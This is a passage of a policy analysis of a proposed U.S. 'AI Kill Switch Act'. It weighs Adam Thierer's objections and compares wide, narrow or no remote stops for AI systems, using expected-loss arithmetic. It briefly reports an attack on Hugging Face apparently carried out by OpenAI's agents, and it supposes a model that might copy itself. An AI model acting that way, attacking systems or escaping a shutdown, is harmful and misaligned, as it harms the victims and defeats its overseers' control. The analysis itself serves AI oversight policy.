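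In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. The government could not have ordered a company to stop the agents before anyone knew whose they were. The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an emergency. An order could still help with a slower problem, or with a company that knows about the danger and refuses to act.

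Thierer also expects the power to be misused. The June order against Anthropic makes this a reasonable fear, but officials issued it under export law, so rejecting the bill would not remove the risk. The draft requires a report to Congress on every emergency order, which might discourage abuse. But it sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public-records laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence behind an order. Thierer's concern about free speech is also more serious for AI models than for most machines, because people use models to find information and write.

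His third objection is that companies would meet the legal minimum and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". The smartphone laws offer little evidence either way. CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015) reports that manufacturers indicated most phones sold in the United States would meet California's standard, but nobody knows what they would have built without that standard. The draft AI bill is vulnerable to the objection because it requires companies to maintain a stop but doesn't expressly require them to test it.

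False confidence in a remote stop would cancel out its benefit only if it led a company to take many more risks. A stop that works 60% of the time leaves 40% of the expected loss. If the company took twice as many risks because it had the stop, the expected loss would be 80% of what it was without one, and at two and a half times as many, the benefit would disappear. That is possible if managers believe the stop always works, so regulators should require realistic drills and publish how often the stop fails.

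Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. The first point limits what the bill can achieve, but a dangerous American model would still be worth stopping. The Reason article also attributes the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States to years of approvals and paperwork. That comparison is weaker because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model, and its revenue threshold exempts small developers.

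The case for requiring companies to have a working stop is stronger than the case for letting officials order its use, because a legal duty to build and test one would address neglect without giving officials a new power they could abuse. Congress should let officials order a stop only under a clear standard, with disclosure of the evidence to the company and prompt outside review.

### Wide, narrow or no stop

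Suppose the AI company could have either the wide stop in the first table or the narrow one that works half as often. After accounting for upkeep, it should have neither if the yearly chance of an emergency is below 0.5%. The narrow stop is better between 0.5% and 1.5%. Above 1.5%, the wide stop is better because its extra effectiveness outweighs the harm from its extra wrongful stops. Frequent attacks would raise the 1.5% threshold.

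A wide stop suits a system whose failures could spread faster than staff can trace them and cause severe or permanent harm, as long as few people depend on the system from hour to hour or those who do have a working fallback. It suits a laboratory testing a model that might copy itself, if the laboratory can protect the trigger and regularly rehearses the stop.

A narrow stop is better for most commercial AI services, where many customers depend on the system and staff can usually trace a problem to one account or function. If a narrow stop would not contain every serious failure, the company can also keep a wide stop and require several people to approve its use.

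Some systems are better without a remote stop. A nurse beside a ventilator can act at least as fast as someone in a distant control room, and can see what will happen to the patient. A remote stop is also of little use if it can't reach the system, as when a developer has published a model's weights and strangers run their own copies. An operator who lacks the resources to guard and test a remote stop should have it removed or disconnected, and make sure someone on site knows how to shut the system down safely.
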